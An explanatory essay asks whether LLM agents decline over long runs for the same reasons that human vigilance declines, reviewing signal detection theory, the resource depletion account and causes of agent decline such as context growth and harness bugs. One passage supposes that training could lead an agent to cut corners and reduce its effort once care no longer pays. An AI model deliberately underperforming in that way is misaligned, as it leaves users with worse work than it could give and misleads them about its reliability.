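# The vigilance decrement and whether AI agents get worse over long runs for the same reasons

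## What is being compared

People who watch for rare signals miss more of them as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have studied it since the Second World War. AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks, also often do worse as a run lengthens. Some researchers now call that decline "fatigue", which suggests that it has the same cause as the human one. Whether it does depends on what causes each decline and on how much the two must share to count as the same.

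The human case comes from British radar observers in wartime, who flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay and watched their scopes for the blips of German submarines. They had extensive training and every reason to try hard, but they still missed more blips as the watch went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Research Council, reports that when the psychologist Norman Mackworth recreated the job in a laboratory, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session.

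The agent task is about as dull as the human one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. This is a minimal version of an agent's work, with no tools to call and nothing to plan. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its existing total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes did not count against later turns.

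Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reports a similar fall on other tasks, from a mean accuracy per step of 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a single-author preprint on mostly small or older models. Agents that had gone wrong also rarely recovered, so early errors may have caused some of the late ones.

### The terms

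*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor one's surroundings and detect rare but critical stimuli. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detections, or the slowing of responses, as monitoring continues. Time on task is how long a person has been at a task without a break. Mental fatigue is the tiredness and reluctance that follow long mental work, and the decrement is only one sign of it.

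An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, traces the usual form of the loop to a 2023 design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. If the task is to fix a bug, the program first sends the model a text containing its instructions and the bug report. The model outputs some reasoning and a request to open a file. The program opens the file, adds its contents to the end of the text and sends the whole text back. The model then outputs its next request, and the loop continues until the model signals that the task is done or the program reaches a limit.

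The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output, including its own earlier outputs. The trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as the sequence of decisions and changes of state from the first step to the last. If the software trims or summarises old text, an early step may no longer be in the context, although it is still part of the trajectory.

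Length is harder to define for an agent's run than for a person's work, because a run can be long in hours, steps or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) without being long in all three. An agent that waits all night for a test to finish adds many hours to its run but perhaps only one step.

### Where an agent's decline can come from

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training has set. To produce a step, the model takes in the context and computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the procedure in these terms for the company's Claude models. In symbols, the next token $x_{t+1}$ comes from a distribution

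$$p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_t$ is the context and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The context grows with every step. In ordinary use $\theta$ stays as it was.

Suppose an agent is making mistakes at its 400th step. If you copy its exact context into a new instance of the same model, the new instance will compute the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between machines, and be just as likely to make the same mistakes. A rested human operator, however, does not become tired by reading a tired operator's log.

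Besides its weights, a model has intermediate values that it computes on the way to each output. Serving systems usually save some of these to avoid processing the whole text again, but the values follow from the context, so the system can discard them and rebuild them from it. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) reports that internal signals drift as a model generates long outputs. This drift is a change in the model's response to a growing text. It is real and may well matter, but it isn't wear, because the model wouldn't carry it over into a different text.

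So the model does not tire, in the sense of being changed by its work, and the cause of any decline during a run must lie elsewhere, most obviously in the context. Albayaydh and colleagues describe software agents that, late in long conversations, reread files they have already processed, repeat tool calls that have already failed, and write redundant summaries that crowd the context further.

The agent also changes files and other parts of its environment. If it writes a faulty function at step 20, the fault is still on the disk at step 200, even if the context has been cleared. This seems to be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a collection of 1,794 annotated coding-agent trajectories in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared only much later.

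The software around the model can also be at fault, as happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In March 2026 Anthropic changed the program so that a session left idle for over an hour would drop its older reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, the program instead kept dropping it at every turn for the rest of the session, as Anthropic explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Someone judging by behaviour alone might have called the agent tired, but a pause triggered the problem, whereas in Mackworth's study a half-hour break restored people to full performance, as Shalev notes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*.

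The last item is the serving system, the machines that run the model for many users at once. In August 2025 Anthropic's servers began to send some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to machines set up for much longer contexts, which made the answers worse. In the worst hour, this affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong machine was likely to stay there for follow-ups. That user would see a session that had been going well get worse and not recover. By its own account, Anthropic never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but the routing fault shows that quality can change over clock time without anyone intending it.

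The argument assumes fixed weights. If a system updates its weights during use, a run can change the model. Much of what is called learning in agents does not change the weights, though. In Reflexion, a 2023 method, an agent that fails writes a critique of its own attempt, stores it as text, and reads it before trying again.

Sampling noise is a milder exception. Because the system picks tokens at random, two runs from an identical context can diverge, and one of them may get worse by bad luck. A draw at step 400 is no more likely to go wrong than a draw at step 4 from the same probabilities, so noise alone causes no downward trend in the accuracy of single steps when averaged over many runs. It can start a decline, however, because an unlucky token stays in the context that every later step uses.

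Agents can still decline, and their decline is no less real than a person's. A fixed procedure can give worse outputs for longer or messier inputs, which is roughly what Sinha and colleagues observed. The argument only narrows down where the cause can be.

### Three senses of "the same"

Performance can fall along a similar curve in two declines as the work goes on. This similarity is the easiest to find and the least informative. The human curve is partly a product of averaging. Hemmerich and colleagues point out that the familiar steep drop followed by a slower one describes groups, and rarely fits individual people's records well. Sinha and colleagues' curves for language models are also averages, over 100 runs of the task.

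Two declines can also have the same function, meaning that they serve the same purpose for the person or agent. A person might withdraw effort from a task when its benefits fall, and put that effort into something more rewarding. An agent could in principle also reduce its effort, if its training had favoured cutting corners once further care no longer brought any benefit. This is possible even with fixed weights, because training could build the policy into them and the growing context could trigger it. Evidence for this explanation would need to show that the decline depends on what is at stake.

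Sharing a mechanism is a stricter requirement than sharing a function, because the same kind of parts must interact in the same way to produce the decline in performance. Some accounts of human effort involve the brain chemicals dopamine and norepinephrine. A model that reduced its effort under similar conditions would share the function with people but have nothing corresponding to the chemistry.

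A shared curve of declining performance is weak evidence of a shared cause. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, explains that detections can fall because people become less able to tell signals from non-signals, adopt a stricter standard for reporting a signal, or don't attend to the display at all. Suppose three people each start by detecting 85 percent of the signals and raising a false alarm on 7 percent of the non-signals, and half an hour later each detects 75 percent of the signals. Their detections plotted over time would be identical, even if each person had declined for a different reason.

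Under the standard mathematical model of detection, the three watchers now have different false alarm rates. The watcher who has become worse at telling signals from non-signals raises false alarms on about 14 percent of non-signals. The rate has dropped to about 3 percent for the one who sees as well as before but wants more evidence before reporting, and it is a little over 6 percent for the one who has been looking away an eighth of the time. The mechanisms differ, and the functions quite possibly do too. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that observers may grow stricter because they learn how rare signals really are, which would make the change a sensible adjustment. Becoming worse at telling signals from non-signals has no benefit. Since three people at the same display can show the same decline for different reasons, a person and a language model can too.

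Rest breaks help people sustain their performance. A manager who knows only that agents and people decline in the same pattern, and not whether the causes are the same, has no reason to expect breaks to help agents too.

### The explanations to be weighed

There are three main accounts of why people's vigilance declines, and more than one could be true. On the depletion account, sustained attention uses up a limited capacity faster than it recovers. On the underload account, a monotonous task engages too little of people's attention, so their minds drift to other things. On the effort-weighing account, people continually weigh the benefit of continuing against what else they could be doing, mostly without noticing, and they ease off when the alternatives seem better.

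The simplest explanation for agents is that errors add up. If an agent has a constant 99 percent chance of getting each step right, only about 37 percent of its hundred-step runs will be free of error. A second explanation is context length, because a model may use a long text less well than a short one, whatever the text contains. A third is self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors, perhaps because it was trained to continue a text in the way it has been going. A fourth possibility is a fatigue-like state, a measurable condition that develops in the model's computation during long outputs and accompanies repetition and neglected instructions. Marwah and colleagues have proposed a Fatigue Index to track this state, though they say the index's axioms are design requirements and not a theory of why the decline occurs.

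## How the human vigilance decrement was found and measured

In 1943 the British air force asked Mackworth how long its radar operators' shifts should be. He built a test that reproduced the monotony of the job but little else about it. Observers watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface one step per second, like the second hand of a clock, and reported when it occasionally skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes according to Shalev, or about 12 times in half an hour according to Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock*, so roughly one movement in every 100 to 150 was a skip.

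Some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between. In the long watches, people missed many more double jumps after the first 30 minutes and their performance stayed low until the end, but the break prevented this decline.

Two more groups did the two-hour watch with something extra to attend to. One group was also waiting for instructions by telephone, and after an hour they received a single message encouraging them to try harder. Waiting for the call made these observers worse overall, but their detections rose sharply once it came. The other group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but the warning made no difference. According to *The vigilance decrement*, telling observers how they were doing (knowledge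 of results) could reduce or even eliminate the decline, as could the telephone call and the break.

The telephone result is hard to interpret because the call both interrupted the watch and encouraged the watcher. The interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement, since the danger-zone warning failed, but that conclusion relies on comparing two groups with different second tasks. Either way, after an hour of watching and very little rest during the call, people could immediately detect signals they had been missing.

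People also get slower. In one early experiment, observers watched a Mackworth clock for double jumps and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As the session went on, they missed more double jumps and took longer to respond to the light. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. On average, observers did best on the clock when they were responding quickly to the light, which suggests that the slowing and the misses come from the same change in the person.

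### How large the loss is and how fast it comes

Mackworth's loss of about 10 percent in half an hour was fairly typical. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies in which people watched for simple visual signals. When he plotted all the results against time, he saw no clear pattern. Sorting the studies by how many signals the observers detected at the start helped. Sorting them by signal rate, signal duration or event rate (the number of items, signals or not, that people must judge per minute) didn't help much. On average, detections fell by about 10 percentage points from their starting level, with half of the loss in the first 15 minutes and almost all of it by 35 minutes.

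These figures are rough. Few of the studies had tested people properly before the watch, so Teichner used the highest score from the first 30 minutes as the starting level. Picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates the later decline. But when a study reported only one score for the first half-hour, that score already included some of the drop, which makes the decline look smaller. Teichner also fitted his curves by eye. The average hides a lot of variation, since the fitted line levelled off near 70 percent for observers who started above 90 percent, but showed no visible decline for those who started between 30 and 40 percent.

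Teichner left one kind of task out of the average because its losses were usually far bigger. In it, observers watch a clock hand sweep around continuously and try to detect a brief pause. Declines were modest when the pause lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds but very large for the shortest pauses. Teichner blamed tired eyes, since the observers had to track the moving hand. If he was right, some of the recorded vigilance decrement comes from eye fatigue rather than a failure of attention.

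The decline can come much sooner. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes demanding tasks in which it appears within the first few minutes, and an experiment with three displays to monitor in which it began with the first signal. Modern laboratory tasks tend to be busier than Mackworth's. Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2022), in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, had 28 students watch four striped patches that rotated in step, ticking 120 times a minute. The students had to press a key when one patch briefly fell out of step, which happened six times a minute. Their performance declined over the 30 minutes, but they were getting about ten times as many signals as Mackworth's observers. Shalev considers it an open question whether declines over minutes and declines over an hour are the same phenomenon.

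Some evidence also comes from more realistic settings. In a simulation of sentry duty, soldiers stood in a foxhole position for three hours and fired a rifle simulator at pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. They became slower to detect the targets as the watch went on.

### Signal detection theory

Detections fell equally for the three watchers in the earlier example, and only their false alarms showed that the causes differed. Early vigilance researchers mostly ignored false alarms. At a symposium in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent argued that they shouldn't, since observers might be missing more signals only because they had begun to demand more evidence before reporting one. When another participant misunderstood him, he drew the basic picture of signal detection theory on the blackboard.

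Suppose each movement of the pointer gives the observer an impression of how far it went. Double jumps give larger impressions on average, but impressions vary, so a normal step sometimes looks like a double jump, or vice versa. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions from signals and non-signals form two overlapping bell curves with the same spread. The observer reports a signal whenever the impression is above some cut-off.

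Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced d-prime, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, $c$, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between them. A positive $c$ means that the observer is reluctant to report signals, and a negative one means that the observer reports them readily. If $H$ is the share of signals reported (the hit rate), $F$ is the share of non-signals reported (the false alarm rate), and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

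$$H = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

The function $z$ reverses $\Phi$, turning a proportion back into a number of standard deviations. Applying it to both equations, then subtracting one from the other or adding them, gives the two formulas that researchers use:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Suppose an observer begins a watch by detecting 90 percent of signals, with false alarms on 5 percent of non-signals. Since $z(0.90)$ is 1.28 and $z(0.05)$ is -1.64, $d'$ is 2.93 and $c$ is 0.18. Half an hour later, the observer detects only 75 percent of signals. The table shows three possible false-alarm rates at that point.

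| | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Later, with fewer false alarms | 0.75 | 0.02 | 2.73 | 0.69 |
| Later, with as many false alarms as before | 0.75 | 0.05 | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| Later, looking away a sixth of the time | 0.75 | 0.042 | 2.41 | 0.53 |

If false alarms fall to 2 percent, sensitivity has barely changed and the observer has mostly become stricter. (For sensitivity not to change at all, false alarms would have to fall to about 1.2 percent.) If false alarms stay at 5 percent, most of the change is a loss of sensitivity. The criterion $c$ still rises in that case, but only because it is measured from the midpoint between the signal and non-signal curves, and that midpoint shifts when the signal curve moves closer to the non-signal curve. The observer's cut-off has not moved relative to the non-signals. A rise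 in $c$ is therefore not enough to show that someone has become more cautious.

The last row of the table shows a problem for the theory. This observer is as sensitive and as strict as before while watching the display, but sometimes looks away and then reports nothing. Hits and false alarms both fall by a sixth, and the formulas interpret this as lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Daydreaming would have the same effect on the numbers. Two American researchers, Jerison and Pickett, suggested in 1963 that vigilance depends on the observer's decisions about whether to attend to the display at all.

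### Which tasks lower sensitivity

The first two experiments to apply the theory to vigilance were published in 1963 and had conflicting results. Broadbent and his colleague Margaret Gregory found that observers became stricter about reporting signals but stayed just as sensitive. However, detections didn't fall in their study, so there was no decrement to explain. J. Mackworth (not Norman) and Taylor used the sweeping clock hand and found that sensitivity ($d'$) fell. It fell even when observers had to choose between alternatives, so reluctance to report a signal couldn't affect the result.

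Later experiments suggested that whether sensitivity fell depended on the task. When J. Mackworth used occasional brighter flashes as signals, sensitivity fell only when the ordinary flashes came quickly rather than slowly. In a direct comparison of the two clocks, it fell with the sweeping hand but not with the jumping pointer of the original test. The decrement on the original test, the most famous example, may therefore not involve any loss of sensitivity.

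In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies classified vigilance tasks by the sense involved, whether there was one source of signals or several, the event rate, and the kind of comparison the observer had to make. In a simultaneous task, the observer has everything needed for the judgement at hand, for example when judging whether two lines are the same length. In a successive task, the observer has to compare the item with a standard held in memory, for example when judging whether a single line is longer than usual. Parasuraman concluded from the published studies that sensitivity fell only in successive tasks with a high event rate, meaning an item at least every 2.5 seconds or so, and it didn't always fall even in those.

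He tested this with sounds. In the simultaneous task, each event was a burst of noise and the signal was a tone embedded in it. In the successive task, each event was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder tone. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute, with the same proportion of signals at both speeds. Listeners rated their confidence after every sound, so he could estimate sensitivity from a range of cut-offs instead of a single pair of hit and false alarm rates. Over three 15-minute blocks, hits and false alarms declined in all four conditions, but $d'$ fell only in the fast successive one.

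Observers became stricter in nearly all of these experiments, whatever the task. Some of this may be the adjustment described earlier, as people learn how rare signals are. Teichner complained that observers usually got a short practice session in which signals were far more frequent than in the watch itself. They would therefore start by expecting too many. An analysis of 30 published studies supports this explanation. According to *The vigilance decrement*, people at first made more reports than there were signals, and the number of reports then fell towards the number of signals.

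The taxonomy did less well in a larger test. See and colleagues (1995) collected 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 conditions, and calculated how much sensitivity fell between the first and last periods of each watch. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71. For tasks with simple sensory signals, the effect was 0.72 in the fast successive conditions, where the taxonomy predicts a decline. But it was 0.74 in the fast simultaneous conditions and 0.91 in the slow simultaneous ones, where the taxonomy predicts none. The last figure comes from only seven conditions. See and colleagues concluded that losses of sensitivity were much more widespread than researchers had thought, and that event rate mattered only in some kinds of task.

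The meta-analysis has two limitations. See and colleagues divided each change by the error term for the effect of time, which normally leaves out stable differences between people. This makes an effect of 0.71 look bigger than it would on the more familiar scale, which divides by the spread between individuals. They also used the sensitivity scores from the original studies, so any flaw in how those scores were calculated would carry over.

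Differences in response speed can also distort comparisons between successive and simultaneous tasks, because checking an item against memory can take longer than comparing two things on a screen, and many experiments count a late response as a miss. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) gave 57 students a 40-minute watch with 1,200 pairs of coloured letters, of which 40 were signals. The successive group had to remember which combinations counted as signals, while the simultaneous group only had to compare the two letters. Beforehand, the researchers adjusted how long the letters stayed on the screen so that everyone began at a similar level. The successive group had a larger decrement only when the analysis imposed a deadline on responses. At least in this task, the extra burden on memory didn't make people's ability to recognise signals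 decline more over time.

### Does sensitivity really fall?

Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged the evidence for lost sensitivity, arguing that false alarms are so rare in many modern vigilance tasks that they can't fall any further. In an experiment with 300 non-signals in each half, an observer who raises a false alarm on one non-signal in 1,000 will usually raise none in the first half. If the observer then becomes stricter, the underlying rate falls, but the count can't go below zero. The formula for $d'$ doesn't work with a false alarm rate of zero, so the experimenter has to substitute a small number, and might well use the same one for both halves. If hits have fallen from 90 to 75 percent, $d'$ then comes out 0.61 lower, even though only the criterion has changed.

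They supported this with an experiment in which people watched a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words were everyday objects. For the second, some were lures, such as the names of animals without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. When the researchers included all the responses, both groups seemed to become less sensitive. When they compared only the targets and the lures, where false alarms were common enough for a fall in them to show, people still became stricter about responding but no longer showed a loss of sensitivity.

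Fraulini and colleagues wrote a critical reply, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature. Thomson and colleagues' argument is strongest for short, easy tasks with hardly any false alarms. It doesn't explain the 1963 result with the sweeping clock hand, because most conditions in that study produced many false alarms and some didn't depend on the criterion. Looking away could explain that result, because observers who miss the display and then have to choose between alternatives can only guess, which lowers the measured $d'$.

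Experimenters can remedy the shortage of false alarms by making signals harder to see. A 1970 review by Swets and Kristofferson recommended this, suggesting a false alarm rate above 2 percent. Jerison objected that the rarity of false alarms was a clue to what happens in a vigil, and that deliberately inducing more might stop the task from testing sustained attention. Teichner went further and left signal detection measures out of his analysis.

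The choice of statistic also matters. Some researchers use A′, a measure meant to estimate sensitivity without assuming bell curves. But the review *The vigilance decrement* describes simulations of observers with fixed sensitivity in which A′ fell whenever the observers' criterion moved away from neutral in either direction. This casts doubt on some recent findings, because the declines they report are small enough that the statistic could have produced them. In one study A′ fell from about 0.926 to 0.905 over a session, and in another, by the review's authors, it fell from about 0.905 to 0.886.

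McCarley and Yamani (2021) found a way to separate all three possibilities by varying the strength of the signals. If an experimenter plots how often people report a signal against how strong it was, the result is an S-shaped curve, called a psychometric curve. A simple version is

$$P(\text{report} \mid x) = (1 - \lambda)\,\Phi\left(\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $x$ is the strength of the signal. An observer who becomes stricter needs stronger signals before reporting them, which increases $\mu$ and moves the whole curve to the right. A loss of sensitivity increases $\sigma$ and makes the curve less steep. Lapses, the moments when the observer isn't attending and doesn't respond to anything, increase $\lambda$ and lower the top of the curve. The strongest signals are the informative ones here. Someone who misses 12 percent of signals that are impossible to overlook is having lapses,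 because neither caution nor slightly worse discrimination would have that effect.

Comparing curves from early and late in the watch, McCarley and Yamani found strong evidence for all three changes: people became stricter, became less sensitive and lapsed more often. But when other researchers applied the same method to a large set of existing data, from a test in which people had to notice a slightly displaced arrow, they found evidence for more lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2025, count only the stricter criterion and the lapses as robust contributors. The historical review, published two months later, doesn't rule out a loss of sensitivity. It recommends re-examining which tasks cause one, using methods that can't produce a false loss.

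Lapses may also be too short for an observer to notice. Gartenberg and colleagues use a computational model in which goal-directed processing breaks down for tens of milliseconds at a time, and does so more often as the watch goes on. A few of these microlapses only slow a response, but many together can cause a miss, particularly if the display is brief or there is a deadline. The model predicts that the delays build up within each trial. Eye tracking in the letter experiment supported this prediction. As the watch went on, people took longer to move from one letter to the other and longer still to respond after looking at the second. If the model is right, lapses and lost sensitivity are less distinct than the curves suggest, because a microlapse during a half-second display could leave the observer with a poorer impression of it without causing a complete miss.

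### When there is no decrement

Signals that stay visible until someone finds them don't seem to produce the decrement. Broadbent had concluded this by 1971, and attributed the decline to brief signals at unexpected times. Stronger signals also improve detection. In one experiment with sounds, turning up the volume halfway through the watch increased detections for the rest of it.

Practice can also remove the decrement. Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained people over several hundred trials until they could do a detection task automatically, and their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. Performance declined only on tasks that still needed deliberate effort.

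The evidence on complex tasks is contradictory. In the experiment mentioned earlier, the decline started immediately when people monitored three displays. But in a series of experiments by Adams and colleagues, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they still missed many signals. Later work found that making a task more mentally demanding can help, but only up to a fairly low limit. Beyond that limit, performance gets worse and the decrement returns.

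Whether a decline appears can also depend on what researchers measure. In two experiments reported in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025), 123 students detected targets while steering in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes. Some measures began to decline earlier than others, and the differences were larger when targets came quickly. Rann and Almor point out that people may be learning the task while their attention is failing. Improvement from practice can hide an early decrement and leave the performance curve flat.

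Other animals show the decrement too. Two-year-old rats get worse at detecting signals over a session, and nicotine, amphetamine or caffeine reverses the decline. Jumping spiders respond less and less over time, much like humans, and caffeine reduces the effect. But dolphins have kept detecting target tones for at least 120 hours without a break. The researchers think this is because dolphins can sleep with one half of the brain at a time.

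## The view that sustained attention uses up a limited resource

The depletion account holds that sustained attention uses up a limited capacity for processing information, and that an unbroken watch leaves too little time for that capacity to recover. On this account, even watching a pointer tick around a blank dial is hard work, because the observer has to judge every movement and be ready for the next one a second later, without a break. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) make this claim in the title of their review, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*.

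Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, describe resource depletion as arguably the majority view among vigilance researchers. In their account, vigilance tasks deplete the executive resources people use to hold information in working memory and keep their attention on a goal. They expect a task to deplete only the resources it uses.

Resource theorists usually state the account in words, but a simple equation makes its predictions easier to see. Suppose the capacity is a store that refills faster the emptier it gets. Let $R$ be the amount left, $R_0$ the full amount, $u$ the rate at which the task uses it, and $k$ the speed of recovery. Then

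$$\frac{dR}{dt} = k(R_0 - R) - u$$

and for someone who starts the watch with a full store,

$$R(t) = R_0 - \frac{u}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right)$$

The store falls quickly at first and levels off once recovery keeps pace with use, roughly matching the average human curve. Anything that raises $u$, such as a higher event rate or having to remember what a normal item looks like, should make the loss bigger. During a rest $u$ is zero, so the store refills. Switching tasks should help only to the extent that the new task doesn't draw on the same store. Keeping watch should also feel effortful and stressful, and more so when the task is harder.

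### How hard the work feels

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate factors including mental demand, effort and frustration. Grier and colleagues (2003) cite several studies in which people rated the workload of vigilance tasks as substantial. This counted against an older theory that monotony simply lowers people's arousal. People also report more distress and less engagement after a vigilance task than before it, and Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews found that these changes grow with the difficulty of the task. In one experiment, the recorded noise of a passing jet raised workload ratings and made observers less sensitive to signals.

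The ratings show that a vigil isn't restful, but they don't show that anything has run out. Someone who is bored and has to keep dragging their attention back to the screen would also report effort, as defenders of the underload account have argued. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023), they hold that switching from a mindless state to a mindful one itself takes effort.

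The distress may also come from being made to do the task. Peter Hancock, who had published a model of stress and sustained attention with Warm in 1989, later argued that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters give people monitoring tasks they wouldn't choose. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events over time, as do people doing surveillance and military monitoring. These examples are good evidence against the claim that the decrement exists only in laboratories, but those people didn't design their own tasks either, so it remains unclear whether they run out of capacity or resent the job.

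### Blood flow in the brain

If attention uses up something physical, the brain's blood supply might show it. Active brain tissue produces carbon dioxide, which widens nearby vessels and lets more blood through. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes experiments that tracked blood flow with an ultrasound probe in a headband. The probe measures how fast blood moves through the middle cerebral artery, which carries about 80 percent of the blood flow in each half of the brain. It can locate activity only to the left or right half, but people can wear it for an entire vigilance task without lying still in a scanner.

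In the first experiment, observers judged pairs of lines for 30 minutes. One group had a simultaneous task, in which the signal was a pair with one line slightly taller than the other. Another had a successive task, in which the signal was a pair with both lines 3 millimetres taller than usual. Pilot tests had matched the two tasks for difficulty. Blood velocity fell along with detections, and it was higher overall in the successive task, which relied on memory. A control group looked at the same lines for 30 minutes with nothing to detect, and their blood velocity stayed level, so just looking at the display doesn't cause the fall.

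A second experiment relieved some observers of the need to watch continuously. All the observers spent 40 minutes looking for planes on a collision course in a simulated air traffic display that changed 30 times a minute. One group heard a voice say "look" shortly before every collision course appeared. Two other groups had cues that were 80 and 40 percent reliable, and a fourth had none. Observers with perfect cues kept up their detections to the end, while the other groups declined, and those without cues did worst by the end. When the planes were faint, blood velocity in the right hemisphere ended in the same order, from highest with perfect cues to lowest with none.

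This is the most impressive result in the series, because a drop in general alertness over time wouldn't explain why the cues mattered. It is also rather narrow, since velocity fell regardless of the cues in the left hemisphere, and in both hemispheres when the planes were dark and easy to see. Warm and colleagues suggest that a task must challenge the brain enough for such differences to be measurable.

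Results from a 12-minute vigil are harder for the resource view to explain. Observers watched for the letter O among Ds and backward Ds, each shown for 40 milliseconds, at a rate of almost one per second. They detected fewer Os as the vigil went on, but neither their blood velocity nor the oxygen level in their frontal lobes declined. Warm and colleagues think that the blood measures may need longer to show a decline. If so, whatever those measures pick up in a long vigil can't be what causes the decrement in a short one.

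Blood velocity is also hard to interpret because Warm and colleagues take it to reflect both how much capacity is available and how much of it the observer is using. Velocity should therefore fall in someone whose capacity has run low, but also in someone who has plenty left and is trying less hard. The passive viewers don't help to separate these cases, since they had no effort to withdraw. Nor does a 40-minute experiment with flashes and bursts of noise, in which detections, false alarms and blood velocity all fell together. Detections and false alarms would also both fall if observers had become stricter about what counted as a signal or were looking away.

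### What happens when the task gets harder

Experimenters can also raise the demand directly and see whether people decline faster. Caggiano and Parasuraman (2004) gave people a vigilance task that depended on spatial judgements and a second task that used either spatial or verbal memory. Performance declined significantly over time only when the second task was spatial. Helton and Russell found in similar experiments that both kinds of memory load made the decrement worse, although spatial memory interfered more with a spatial vigilance task. The results differ on verbal memory, but both fit the idea that tasks compete for specific resources.

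Other experiments fit this view less well. In *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024) showed everyone the same sequence of displays and varied only the instructions. Most displays were rows of arrows, and the signal was a central arrow well above or below its neighbours. People with one task responded only to that signal, while people with two tasks also had to stop a red countdown whenever one appeared. Detections started at 94 percent with one task and 96 percent with two, and fell at much the same rate in both groups (120 people in total).

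The researchers compared these groups with 120 people from their earlier studies, who had also reported which way the arrows pointed. The comparison excludes the half of participants in all of these studies who received a weak electric current through the scalp. The decline was steeper with three tasks, which is consistent with depletion, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the old studies and the new one. People with three tasks also detected only 82 percent of signals in the first block, so they may have been struggling with the instructions before fatigue had time to build up.

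A resource theorist could answer that two easy tasks don't exceed the available capacity and three do. That would explain these data, but not an earlier study by Luna and colleagues with the same three versions, in which performance declined with one task and with three but held steady with two. If sustained attention depletes a resource, the single task should have been the least tiring. However, Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo expected to find the same pattern and didn't, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the earlier result.

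Researchers have usually raised demand by adding a memory load, and here too the results conflict. Gartenberg and colleagues, as described earlier, found that it made the decrement no steeper. Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*. They had 30 people do a line-length task with and without a memory load on separate days. The two versions were matched for perceptual difficulty, and the researchers expected a larger decline with the memory load. Accuracy dropped from 91 percent in the first quarter to 89 percent afterwards, with no reliable difference between the versions. Such a small decline leaves little room for a difference, so this is weak evidence against an effect of memory load. However, false alarms were more common without the memory load, which is the opposite of what the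 theory predicts. The team's simulations suggest that keeping the target in mind may have helped people prepare before the lines appeared.

Guidetti and colleagues describe a study in which Desmond and colleagues showed people pairs of digits and used size to mark the signal. People's performance declined more steeply when they only had to compare the two digits in a pair than when they had to remember the size of the previous pair.

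The evidence for an effect of event rate is somewhat better, though the effect appears only in some kinds of task. Guidetti and colleagues cite a simulated cybersecurity job in which performance suffered more when alerts came faster. But a higher event rate gives people less time for each item, so they may make more mistakes because they're rushed. The results support depletion only if the difference between fast and slow conditions grows as the watch goes on.

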